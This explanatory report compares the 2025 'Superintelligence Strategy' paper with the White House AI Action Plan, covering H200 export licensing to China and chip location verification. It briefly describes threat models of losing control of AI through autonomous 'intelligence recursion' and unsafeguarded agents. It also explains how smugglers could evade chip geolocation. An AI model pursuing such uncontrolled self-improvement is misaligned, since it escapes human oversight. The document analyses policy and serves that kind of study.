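# The 2025 Superintelligence Strategy and America's AI Action Plan: Which Competitiveness Measures Washington Adopted

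## The two documents and what counts as adoption

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on artificial intelligence and national security, was published in March 2025. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #49*). The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a policy document, on July 23, 2025. The two overlap a good deal. Both call for chip factories in the United States, more AI in the armed forces, and attention to the supply of drones. But the White House wants the United States to win a race for AI dominance, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect an open bid for dominance to provoke sabotage or worse, and they pair their proposals for a stronger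 economy and military with measures of restraint.

### The paper

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They see three threats as AI advances toward that level.

*Superintelligence Strategy* first considers rival states. If AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) can do the work of skilled employees, a country's economic power will depend on how many AI chips it has to run them. AI could also yield new weapons. A lesser "superweapon", such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure in a single attack, would let its owner subdue other states while nuclear deterrence still held. A greater one would end that deterrence, for instance by revealing the position of every submarine and mobile missile launcher. The paper calls the result a strategic monopoly, in which one state has complete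 dominance and its rivals survive at its discretion.

The second threat is terrorism. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that, despite limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. With step-by-step help from an AI system, a similar group might release an engineered pathogen. Much of the paper's case for restraint rests on the claim that attackers have the advantage here, because pathogens spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, and power and water systems often run for years on unpatched software. Where defenders have the advantage, the paper accepts wide access to a technology.

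Third, people could lose control of AI. This might happen slowly, as companies and armies hand over decisions they can no longer follow, or abruptly, when one person releases a capable agent without safeguards. Superintelligence Strategy's main concern here is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and the paper considers loss of control likely if such a process runs at full speed.

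Hendrycks and colleagues reject three existing answers to these threats. The hands-off strategy imposes no safety tests on developers, allows chip sales to any buyer, including adversaries, and welcomes the open release of the most advanced models. They call it neither credible nor coherent as security policy because it arms both terrorists and rivals. The second strategy is a voluntary moratorium that would halt development once AI showed dangerous abilities. They reject it because militaries want those abilities and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The monopoly strategy is a government crash program to reach superintelligence first, modeled on the Manhattan Project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a program in November 2024. They object that satellites would spot the site, that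 many of the best researchers it would need are Chinese nationals, and that Beijing would be unlikely to wait for the result without responding.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a combination of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Its form of deterrence is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that races for a strategic monopoly threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control, so they have reason to disable its project before it finishes. They could steal model weights (the learned parameters that make a model work), corrupt a training run, attack a data center's cooling system over the network or, at the extreme, bomb the site. Because such projects are easy to damage and very hard to protect, each state can expect sabotage if it goes too far, which should restrain them all. The paper argues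 that this situation already exists between the great powers but needs upkeep through agreed rules and mutual inspection. It says it is not advocating attacks. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, counts MAIM among a range of proposals that adapt nuclear strategy to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended it against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

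Nonproliferation is meant to keep AI chips, model weights and dangerous abilities from "rogue actors", the paper's term for terrorist groups and small pariah states. Threats of retaliation may not deter such actors. Its measures include licenses and location tracking for chips, better security at AI companies and mandatory government tests of safeguards.

The competitiveness chapter contains the measures that most resemble later American policy. In brief, it proposes that a state should:

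- secure a supply of drones and their parts that does not depend on Chinese manufacturers, and set up hotlines and similar arrangements so that drone encounters do not start a war;
- bring AI into military command and cyberattack, with explicit human approval for severe or escalatory strikes;
- subsidize domestic factories for advanced AI chips, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off the West's supply;
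- give foreign AI scientists reliable visas and residency, as a matter separate from wider immigration and border policy;
- hold AI agents to legal duties of reasonable care toward the public, honesty, and loyalty to the person they serve;
- tie each agent by an identifier to a legal entity with humans behind it, and build up insurance, reputation systems and other institutions of trust around agents;
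- put off any decision to grant AI systems rights;
- use AI forecasting to give leaders and the public better information;
- share the gains from automation, perhaps through a tax on AI services with rebates and, in the longer run, by giving every citizen control over a portion of computing power.

Superintelligence Strategy places export controls under two pillars, competitiveness and nonproliferation. A diagram at the start of the competitiveness chapter pairs them with domestic manufacturing as a way to guarantee access to chips, but the detailed proposals appear under nonproliferation.

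The competitiveness measures are secondary in *Superintelligence Strategy*. After the chapter on MAIM, the paper tells readers that its principal idea is complete and that they may skip to the conclusion. It also matches six specific threats with responses: deterrence for superweapons and a runaway recursion, nonproliferation for terrorism and unleashed agents, and competitiveness for the shift of economic power toward whoever owns the chips and the slow erosion of human control. Under this scheme, a government that adopted every competitiveness measure and nothing else would leave four of the six threats unanswered.

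### The Action Plan

The Action Plan originated before the paper. On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) published the following week. The order set a policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and gave three senior aides 180 days to submit a plan for doing so. The aides were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency; and the national security adviser, a post that Secretary of State Marco Rubio held by July. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, credits the three with writing the finished plan.

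Dean Ball, a policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that he personally did the drafting for the vast majority of the process. Agencies sent in comments, some of them contradictory, and whoever was drafting had to settle the conflicts.

Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, puts the number of federal actions in the plan at more than 90. They fall under three pillars:

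- Accelerating innovation covers the removal of regulations, support for open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), adoption of AI by government and the military, and research into how AI systems work and fail.
- Building infrastructure covers permits for data centers, the electric grid, chip factories, training for electricians and other trades, and cybersecurity.
- International diplomacy and security covers the export of American AI to allies, controls on what reaches adversaries, tests of advanced models for security risks, and biosecurity.

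The plan's mix of measures does not fit any of the strategies that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject. It includes export controls and government testing of models, which a pure hands-off policy would not, and it does not propose a crash program to build superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* (2025) called the plan's attention to safety surprisingly strong, but objected that the plan "forgoes AI nonproliferation" and treats AI as a zero-sum race.

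Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan*, another law firm's analysis, describes three executive orders that Trump signed the day the plan was published. "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" tells agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" shortens environmental review and offers federal land and money. "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" supports exporting complete packages, from chips to applications. The first parts of the plan to gain legal force therefore concerned procurement, construction and exports. Its recommendations on chip smuggling, model testing and biosecurity still needed separate action.

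### What each instrument can do

The Action Plan has no legal force. Ball called it "more of a report", and Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio say its purpose is to recommend policy. An agency can ignore a recommendation without breaking the law, though its head may have to explain why to the president.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Agencies must follow it, but only within existing law and the funding Congress has approved. Order 14179 states both conditions in its last section and adds that it creates no rights enforceable in court. A later president can revoke an order by signing another, as Trump did with the Biden administration's main order on AI.

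Agency rules reach further because they can bind companies and individuals directly and carry penalties. For example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes export controls on chips under powers delegated by Congress. An agency cannot make such rules without that delegation, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The plan suggests that the Federal Communications Commission look into state AI laws, but Arnold & Porter caution that even if the commission claimed the power to override those laws, courts might strike down its rule on these grounds.

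An act of Congress is the strongest of the four instruments. According to Arnold & Porter, only Congress can displace state AI regulation wholesale. Only Congress can appropriate money for chip factories. An act also requires the most votes, since most bills need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster.

If a proposal in Superintelligence Strategy also appears in the Action Plan, the administration favored it in July 2025, but companies had to comply only once it was in a rule or statute.

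### A test for adoption

A measure proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* counts as adopted if Washington took the same step, for the same purpose, and with the limits the paper set. A measure may meet some of these criteria but not others, and the ones it fails are often more informative than the ones it meets.

Whether the Action Plan adopted a measure depends partly on how strong its version is. Superintelligence Strategy calls for AI chips that can report their location and shut down in unauthorized countries. The Action Plan has agencies "explore" the use of location features, which moves in the same direction but doesn't require anyone to install them.

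Purpose is harder to judge, because a single measure can serve several. A chip factory in Arizona reduces dependence on Taiwan whatever its sponsors intended. Still, the two documents have very different general purposes. Trump set the goal of dominance about six weeks before the paper appeared, and the White House titled its plan "Winning the Race". Hendrycks and colleagues say that deterrence should replace "winning the race to superintelligence". In the White House plan, dominance mostly means having the largest AI ecosystem, setting global standards and gaining the economic and military benefits. That is well short of a strategic monopoly, though the Chinese government might see it as more threatening.

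Superintelligence Strategy places some limits on particular measures, such as requiring human approval for escalatory attacks. Other limits apply to the whole strategy, which combines competition with controls that keep AI from terrorists and a standoff that discourages any bid for monopoly. A drone program with its own hotline would therefore satisfy the paper's chapter on competitiveness but could still be part of a policy that conflicts with the strategy as a whole. An appendix suggests a few yardsticks, including the share of high-end AI chips made domestically, which measures competitiveness, and the number of such chips whose location is unknown, which measures nonproliferation. A country could easily improve on one while slipping on the other.

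### Did the plan's authors draw on the paper?

A match between the two documents does not show that one influenced the other, because much of the competitiveness chapter was already familiar in Washington before March 2025. Congress had subsidized chip factories through the CHIPS Act of 2022, and BIS had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since the same year. Superintelligence Strategy takes both policies as given. It measures China's spending on chips in units of "a U.S. CHIPS Act" and says that existing export controls need to be more thorough. Its evidence on visas comes from a 2020 survey, and it cites think-tank work from 2024 on drones and on chips that need regular authorization to keep running. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly added MAIM and the argument that the familiar measures belong in one strategy with it.

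There is good evidence that the paper's ideas reached the White House. When the administration asked for public suggestions before writing the plan, the center's advocacy arm sent a submission built on the paper's three pillars (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*). Its director had already urged policymakers to put the strategy into action (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*). Ball took up his post in mid-April (MeriTalk, *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*), about a month after the paper came out.

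The plan includes some of what the fund asked for. The closest match is its recommendation that agencies collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, which the fund wanted so that the United States could deter rivals from destabilizing AI development. But the plan omits the offensive cyber capabilities that the fund proposed to make the deterrent credible, along with its proposals for streamlined immigration and stronger reporting requirements on AI developers. The fund also asked for mandatory location verification on advanced chips, which the plan recommends only exploring.

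There is no direct evidence that the paper influenced the plan. The plain-text copy of the plan in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, does not mention the paper, superintelligence or MAIM (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The footnotes to the plan's opening pages cite executive orders, statutes, a federal standards document and a speech by Vice President Vance. The center had every reason to claim a success, but it credited the plan's sensible parts to the expertise of those who developed it and claimed no credit for itself. This does not rule out influence, since White House staff rarely cite the people who persuaded them. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law, Ball recalled messages from a great many people, including high-school acquaintances he had not heard from in nearly two decades (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). The paper may have been one of many inputs, but its overlap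 with the plan is no larger than one would expect if the drafters had never read it.

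## Selling AI chips to China

By July 2025, the Trump administration had begun to loosen controls on AI chip exports to China, although these had looked like the most secure of the measures in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The Biden administration had barred sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, noted that President Trump was expected to tighten the restrictions further. The Action Plan also supported the restrictions, as the newsletter Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* pointed out that July. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved licenses to send nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese companies.

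### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made the H20 for the Chinese market and kept its performance below the Biden administration's limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it would need a license to ship even this chip. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, lobbied Trump in person to drop the restriction. According to Phenomenal World (2025), a magazine of political economy, he argued that the United States was better off if China depended on US-designed chips than if it had none. In mid-July, about a week before the White House published the Action Plan, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses.

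In August, Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses. The legal basis was doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for license applications. When Nvidia reported its results at the end of August, the government had not yet published a regulation for collecting the money.

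The H200 is a much stronger chip, which Nvidia introduced in 2023 for customers worldwide. In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping that autumn and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it. The government's share rose to 25%, collected as a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Congress can tax imports, so this route avoided the constitutional problem, at least in form.

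BIS put the decision into its rules in January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such applications. Under the new policy, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes it, officials review each application individually, subject to security conditions. The main ones are:

- The chip must score below 21,000 on a measure called total processing performance and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
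- The computing power that a company ships to China in a given product cannot exceed half of what it ships to American customers in the same product.
- The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.
- The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers and preventing unauthorized remote use.

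A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 15,832. AMD's MI325X scores just under 21,000, so BIS may have set the limit high enough to include it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above the limit.

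### Approvals and deliveries

Beijing was wary of the chips that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell. At the end of July 2025, two weeks after the H20 reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over allegations that the chip contained "backdoors" for tracking or disabling it, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, describes H200 chips piling up in Hong Kong in late 2026 while the Chinese government held back approvals.

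On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released confidential U.S. license records under the Export Control Reform Act. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved about a quarter of that number. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba among the approvals. Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. The Pentagon added some recipients only after BIS had approved their licenses. The list mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and does not by itself prohibit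 exports.

The approvals set the maximum number of chips that could be sold, and the records do not establish how many reached China. The licenses date from December 2025 to May 2026, and their entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Shipments evidently followed, since Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips. If all of them were H200s, the government's 25% share of the revenue would have been about $600 million.

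Reporters also found disagreement within the administration. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the BIS chief, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he sometimes had staff approve exports over other departments' objections, as Stanciuc recounts. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review sensitive license applications alongside BIS. If the account, which rests on anonymous sources, is accurate, one of the main checks in the January policy was weaker in practice than on paper. A week earlier, Caputo and Curi (2026) had reported in *Scoop* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled new curbs on Nvidia's China sales although Trump had approved action three times.

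On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's obstruction and political pressure in Washington are both likely causes. Huang had resigned the previous week amid scrutiny of his ties to the head of a firm under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips. The day before Kress spoke, the administration had also tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centers, but it had not withdrawn permission to sell the H200 to China.

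### How much computing power the chips provide

The chips differ mainly in arithmetic speed and memory. Training a model is largely arithmetic. When a trained model produces an answer, the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits how fast it can respond. The table gives approximate figures from Nvidia's specifications. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which was still Nvidia's main line in November 2026.

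| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Sales to China under the January 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 × 10¹⁵ | 2,400 | 4.0 | Below the ceiling |
| H200 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 15,800 | 4.8 | Below the ceiling |
| B200 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 36,000 | 8.0 | Above the ceiling |

The H200 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20 and a little under half as fast as the B200, but its memory bandwidth is only a fifth higher than the H20's. The H20 was therefore poorly suited to training but good for running finished models, which is why Phenomenal World called it extremely valuable even though it was not among the best chips available. The H200 is good at both, but it is falling further behind the newest chips. In January 2026 Nvidia announced Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, for delivery in the second half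 of the year, with a memory bandwidth of about 22 terabytes per second.

A calculation shows what a large order could do. Suppose that a Chinese company puts 100,000 H200s to work on one model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this. The total is:

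100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of mid-2025. It also found that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold each year. If that continued, a frontier training run at the end of 2026 would take around 4 × 10²⁷ operations. This extrapolation is rough because companies rarely publish the figures. On these assumptions, 100,000 H200s would need more than three years to match one training run by a leading American company.

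The example is close to what Nvidia sold to China in a single quarter. If Tencent's 150,000 approved chips were all H200s, they could in about 90 days perform the estimated computation used to train Grok 4. All of the approved chips together, if they were H200s in one system, could perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations in the same time, or about two-thirds of the estimated frontier run. But several companies would divide the chips, some are AMD's, and much of their time would go to serving customers. The licenses would have let several Chinese companies train models at a scale that only the leading American developers had reached by 2025, but they would not have put China ahead.

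### Rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives separate reasons for restricting chips, and some count more strongly against sales to China than others. Its nonproliferation chapter concerns rogue actors, and it treats China as a possible partner in guarding chips because China also has little to gain if terrorists acquire them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips with uranium, which the Cold War powers kept from others while holding large stocks themselves. A documented sale to Tencent is therefore not proliferation in the paper's sense.

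Two indirect risks remain. The first is diversion, because a buyer can resell chips or rent them out, and American inspectors cannot easily check a Chinese data center. The House committee says the released records include requests by Nvidia to rely on possible smuggling fronts to facilitate its sales. If that is right, the licensing system risked giving legal cover to middlemen it should have screened out. The second risk comes from the models trained with the chips. Chinese developers publish many of their strongest models with open weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that open-weight AI makes misuse easier. Extra computing power for a Chinese company could therefore help a terrorist group that never obtains a chip. The January policy addressed diversion by screening buyers and limiting remote use, but it placed no condition on the release of models trained with the chips.

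### Relative power

The paper's economic argument weighs much more heavily against the sales. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI chips the "currency of economic power" because chips run the agents that could replace skilled employees. In this sense, a chip in Shenzhen adds to China's workforce whatever its owner uses it for. By this reasoning, even the H20 was a significant export, because running agents depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

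The effect of a sale on the balance between the two countries depends on what each would have had without it. Chinese developers were short of chips. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, a Brookings paper, puts China's top models several months or more behind American ones and says limited access to computing power constrains Chinese laboratories. Domestic production could fill only part of the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce no more than 200,000 that year. BIS later approved the sale of more than four times as many foreign chips to China in six months. Huawei's output may have grown since, but the comparison suggests that the licenses, if fully used, would have added substantially to the chips China could make itself.

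Sales to China could also leave fewer chips for American buyers. When the administration reversed the H20 ban in July 2025, Nvidia could not quickly increase production, and Tao Burga, a technology policy researcher quoted by Transformer, said that more chips for China would mean fewer for the United States. The January 2026 policy addressed this objection with its requirement on American orders and its volume cap. But the cap is loose. It is tied to American sales of the same product, so the more H200s American companies buy, the more Nvidia may send to China. A limit based on China's total computing power would have dealt more directly with the concern about relative strength.

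Superintelligence Strategy has a gap on this subject. In the April 2025 text, the passage on chip factories ends by announcing a turn to "a restrictive rather than constructive AI chip strategy", but the next heading is immigration. The online edition's contents list numbers these two passages 6.2.1 and 6.2.3, as though a section between them had been removed. Neither edition's contents list has an entry for such a strategy elsewhere in the chapter. The missing section, if there was one, may have argued for denying chips to China on economic grounds. In the surviving text, that argument is scattered across several places: the passage on chips as currency, the diagram that pairs export controls with domestic factories, and the criticism of a hands-off strategy that would let companies sell chips to adversaries.

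The administration only partly adopted that hands-off strategy. It kept Blackwell chips off the Chinese market and required a license for every sale, but it allowed other chips to be sold to China, the paper's main example of a rival state, and took a share of the revenue. That share gives the government a financial reason to approve licenses, which makes licensing a weaker way to preserve a lead.

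### The balance on which deterrence rests

The effect on deterrence is harder to judge. Under MAIM, a state holds back because its rivals can find and disable its project. An American lead in chips does not make American data centers harder to sabotage, and a Chinese cluster of H200s would be as vulnerable as any other. Sales on the scale that BIS approved would therefore not have undermined deterrence on their own.

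Selling chips to China might have made the rivalry more stable. Superintelligence Strategy warns that a state may act while it still can if it expects a rival to gain a strategic monopoly. A China with very little computing power would have more reason to fear this, and extra chips could make it less desperate. But they would also let a Chinese project advance faster, leaving the United States less time to detect it and decide what to do. Which effect is larger depends on how close either country is to a breakthrough that would threaten the other.

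Licensed sales help the United States monitor its rival, because American officials learn from license applications who is buying chips and how many they want. Officials lack this information when a Chinese company buys from Huawei or a smuggler. They would learn more if the chips could report their location, but the January policy did not require it. Beijing's effort to steer its companies toward domestic chips will make Chinese projects less visible from outside.

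*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would hurt the West's AI industry much more than China's. But Nvidia's H200s also come from Taiwanese factories. If Chinese companies came to depend on them, an invasion would hurt China more than it would otherwise, and the gap would narrow. Export controls that push China toward self-sufficiency have the opposite effect. The paper does not discuss this tension between its support for export controls and its concern about Taiwan.

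None of this seems to have motivated the policy. When Trump announced the H200 decision, he promised to protect national security and cited American jobs, manufacturing and the benefit to taxpayers. He did not present the sales as a way to reassure Beijing that Washington was not seeking a monopoly.

### The argument over dependence

The administration's main strategic argument for the sales was the one Huang had used for the H20. Developers who train and run their models on Nvidia chips write code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that code to another company's chips takes time and money. By this argument, Huawei has fewer customers and less help improving its software as long as Chinese developers stay with CUDA. In July 2025 Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology, and described the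 H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Huang was still making the case in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

*Export Controls Risk Forfeiting the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in RealClearMarkets, argues that the United States can stay ahead only if the global AI ecosystem, from chips and cloud services to software and standards, continues to run on American technology. If export controls force China to build a complete alternative, the article argues, China could later compete with the United States by selling it to the rest of the world.

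A related defense of the sales is that superintelligence may not be near. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* traces the critics' alarm to a belief that it is. If they are wrong, the article argues, strict controls may achieve little while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a temporary lead in computing power is worth most if something decisive happens while it lasts. But the article based its premise on a claim that AI progress had plateaued, which no longer holds after the advances of 2026. The same reasoning now supports the controls more than the sales.

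Critics of the sales included officials who had built the Biden administration's controls. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that the H20 reversal threatened American dominance for the sake of "one chipmaker's near-term profits". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the H200 decision "nuts". American Compass, a conservative think tank, also objected. Its paper *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* argues that any export of advanced AI chips to China supports the Chinese military, either directly or by strengthening China's leading laboratories. It also predicts that China will learn from Nvidia and then push it out, as it has done with other foreign companies.

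David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank, thinks computing power will probably decide the competition. He says China's best chips are falling further behind America's, in good part because of export controls. If he is right, the fear of a strong Chinese alternative is premature, and selling H200s relieves China's shortage when it hurts most. Supporters of the sales can reply that Huawei's chips are behind partly because Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's, and that a long enough shortage would force them to switch to Huawei's.

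The events of 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence on this dispute. Companies' requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese demand for American hardware remained strong. But a plan to keep China dependent requires Beijing's cooperation, and the Chinese government could see the risk of dependence as well as Lutnick could, since his remark about addiction had been public. It mostly refused to cooperate, limiting purchases and pressing companies to use domestic chips.

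China's dependence on American chips would also give Washington less leverage than the argument implies. A threat to stop sales affects only future deliveries, and chips already in Chinese data centers would keep working for years. The location-based shutdown that Hendrycks and colleagues favor would extend US leverage to chips already sold. But China would have good reason to refuse chips with this feature, since it has already objected to the H20 over a suspected similar capability.

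## Tracking AI chips and stopping smuggling

Some AI chips reach China without a license. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats smuggling as part of "compute security", which means knowing where high-end AI chips are and keeping them from rogue actors. The paper proposes that the chips help by reporting their own location. The administration's main step, a November 2026 rule, instead relies on sellers and data center operators to find out who is using the chips.

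### Compute security in the paper

*Superintelligence Strategy* first proposes licensing sales of high-end AI chips. The seller would apply to an agency such as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license that identifies the chip, its recipient and any intended transfers. A company with a good record could earn an exemption if it notified the authorities of every resale or relocation. The paper expects that the government could introduce the system quickly and without holding up legitimate trade, because BIS already licenses exports.

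*Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for more enforcement officers to visit data centers in person, because records help only if someone compares them with the chips. It gives the example of a facility in Singapore that acquires chips under a valid license and then sends them illegally to China. An inspector would find fewer chips than the inventory listed. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras could confirm that the chips were still there, and satellite images could reveal undeclared data centers. Owners would have to dispose of broken or obsolete chips under supervision, so that smugglers could not buy hardware recorded as scrap.

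The remaining measures would be built into the chip itself, and manufacturers could add most of them by updating its firmware, the low-level code that controls the hardware. A chip might need a new cryptographic authorization at regular intervals to keep working, or connect only to other chips on an approved list. It might run finished models but need permission to train new ones. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect these measures to be foolproof. They want the firmware to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work.

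### How a chip can show where it is

A location check relies on the limited speed of signals. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. One form of the check works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the result.
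3. The landmark stops the timer and verifies the signature, which only that chip could have produced.
4. The landmark multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of the signal. The chip cannot be farther away than the result.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 2 milliseconds. The signal had at most 1 millisecond to travel each way, so the chip is within 200 km. This rules out China, because a round trip from Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. It does not prove that the chip is in Singapore, because parts of Malaysia and Indonesia are also within 200 km. If a second landmark, in Kuala Lumpur, also receives a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 km of both landmarks. That area includes southern Malaysia and a strip of Sumatra but not Singapore.

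A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. An ordinary computer in Singapore could not impersonate a chip in Shenzhen, because it would lack the chip's key and would have to forward the request to the chip and wait for the reply.

The method still has weaknesses. A slow response proves little, since congestion or an indirect cable route can make a nearby chip seem to be abroad. Anyone who extracts the key can build a device that impersonates the chip. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would make the circle's radius 50 percent larger. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. Officials would then know the chip was missing but not where it was, which is why the paper combines location checks with authorizations that expire.

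Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a chip could be located to within tens to hundreds of kilometers, which they consider enough to identify the country. That often would not be enough to confirm that a chip is in Singapore, though it would distinguish Southeast Asia from China. Even an exact location would not reveal who was using the chip over the internet.

### The Action Plan and the Chip Security Act

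The Action Plan's enforcement section, as reproduced by AGORA, recommends that agencies "explore" location features. It also recommends that the Commerce Department work with intelligence officials to learn where chips are being diverted, and expand end-use monitoring in those countries, especially where BIS has no export control officer. End-use monitoring means checking that buyers are doing what they told the licensing office they would.

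The plan's recommendation on monitoring is close to the call for inspections in Superintelligence Strategy, but it sets no target for the number of officers or visits. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that the Bureau of Industry and Security had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. The plan's enforcement section also does not propose a record for each chip, notice of resales or supervised disposal.

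America's AI Action Plan is more specific about chip manufacturing than Superintelligence Strategy, which mentions manufacturing components only in passing. The United States and its allies restrict exports of the major machines that make chips but leave many of their subsystems uncontrolled, and the plan recommends new controls on those subsystems. Such controls would slow China's own chip production but would do little about terrorists, who would not be making their own chips.

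Congress had a stronger proposal on chip location. Senator Tom Cotton, Republican of Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, two months before the White House published its plan. Members of both parties introduced a House version. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department six months from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had left its declared location or been tampered with. This is much closer to the paper's proposal than the plan's "explore" wording, although the bill would not make chips shut down if moved.

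Nvidia objected to building such controls into its hardware and argued in August 2025 that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers. In December it confirmed that it had developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The software weakened the argument that location checks were impractical, but smugglers would have no reason to install it.

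The laboratory tests that BIS required for H200s bound for China were meant to verify the chips' performance specifications, according to the Federal Register. They would also have been a convenient point to check for location features.

### How much smuggling there is

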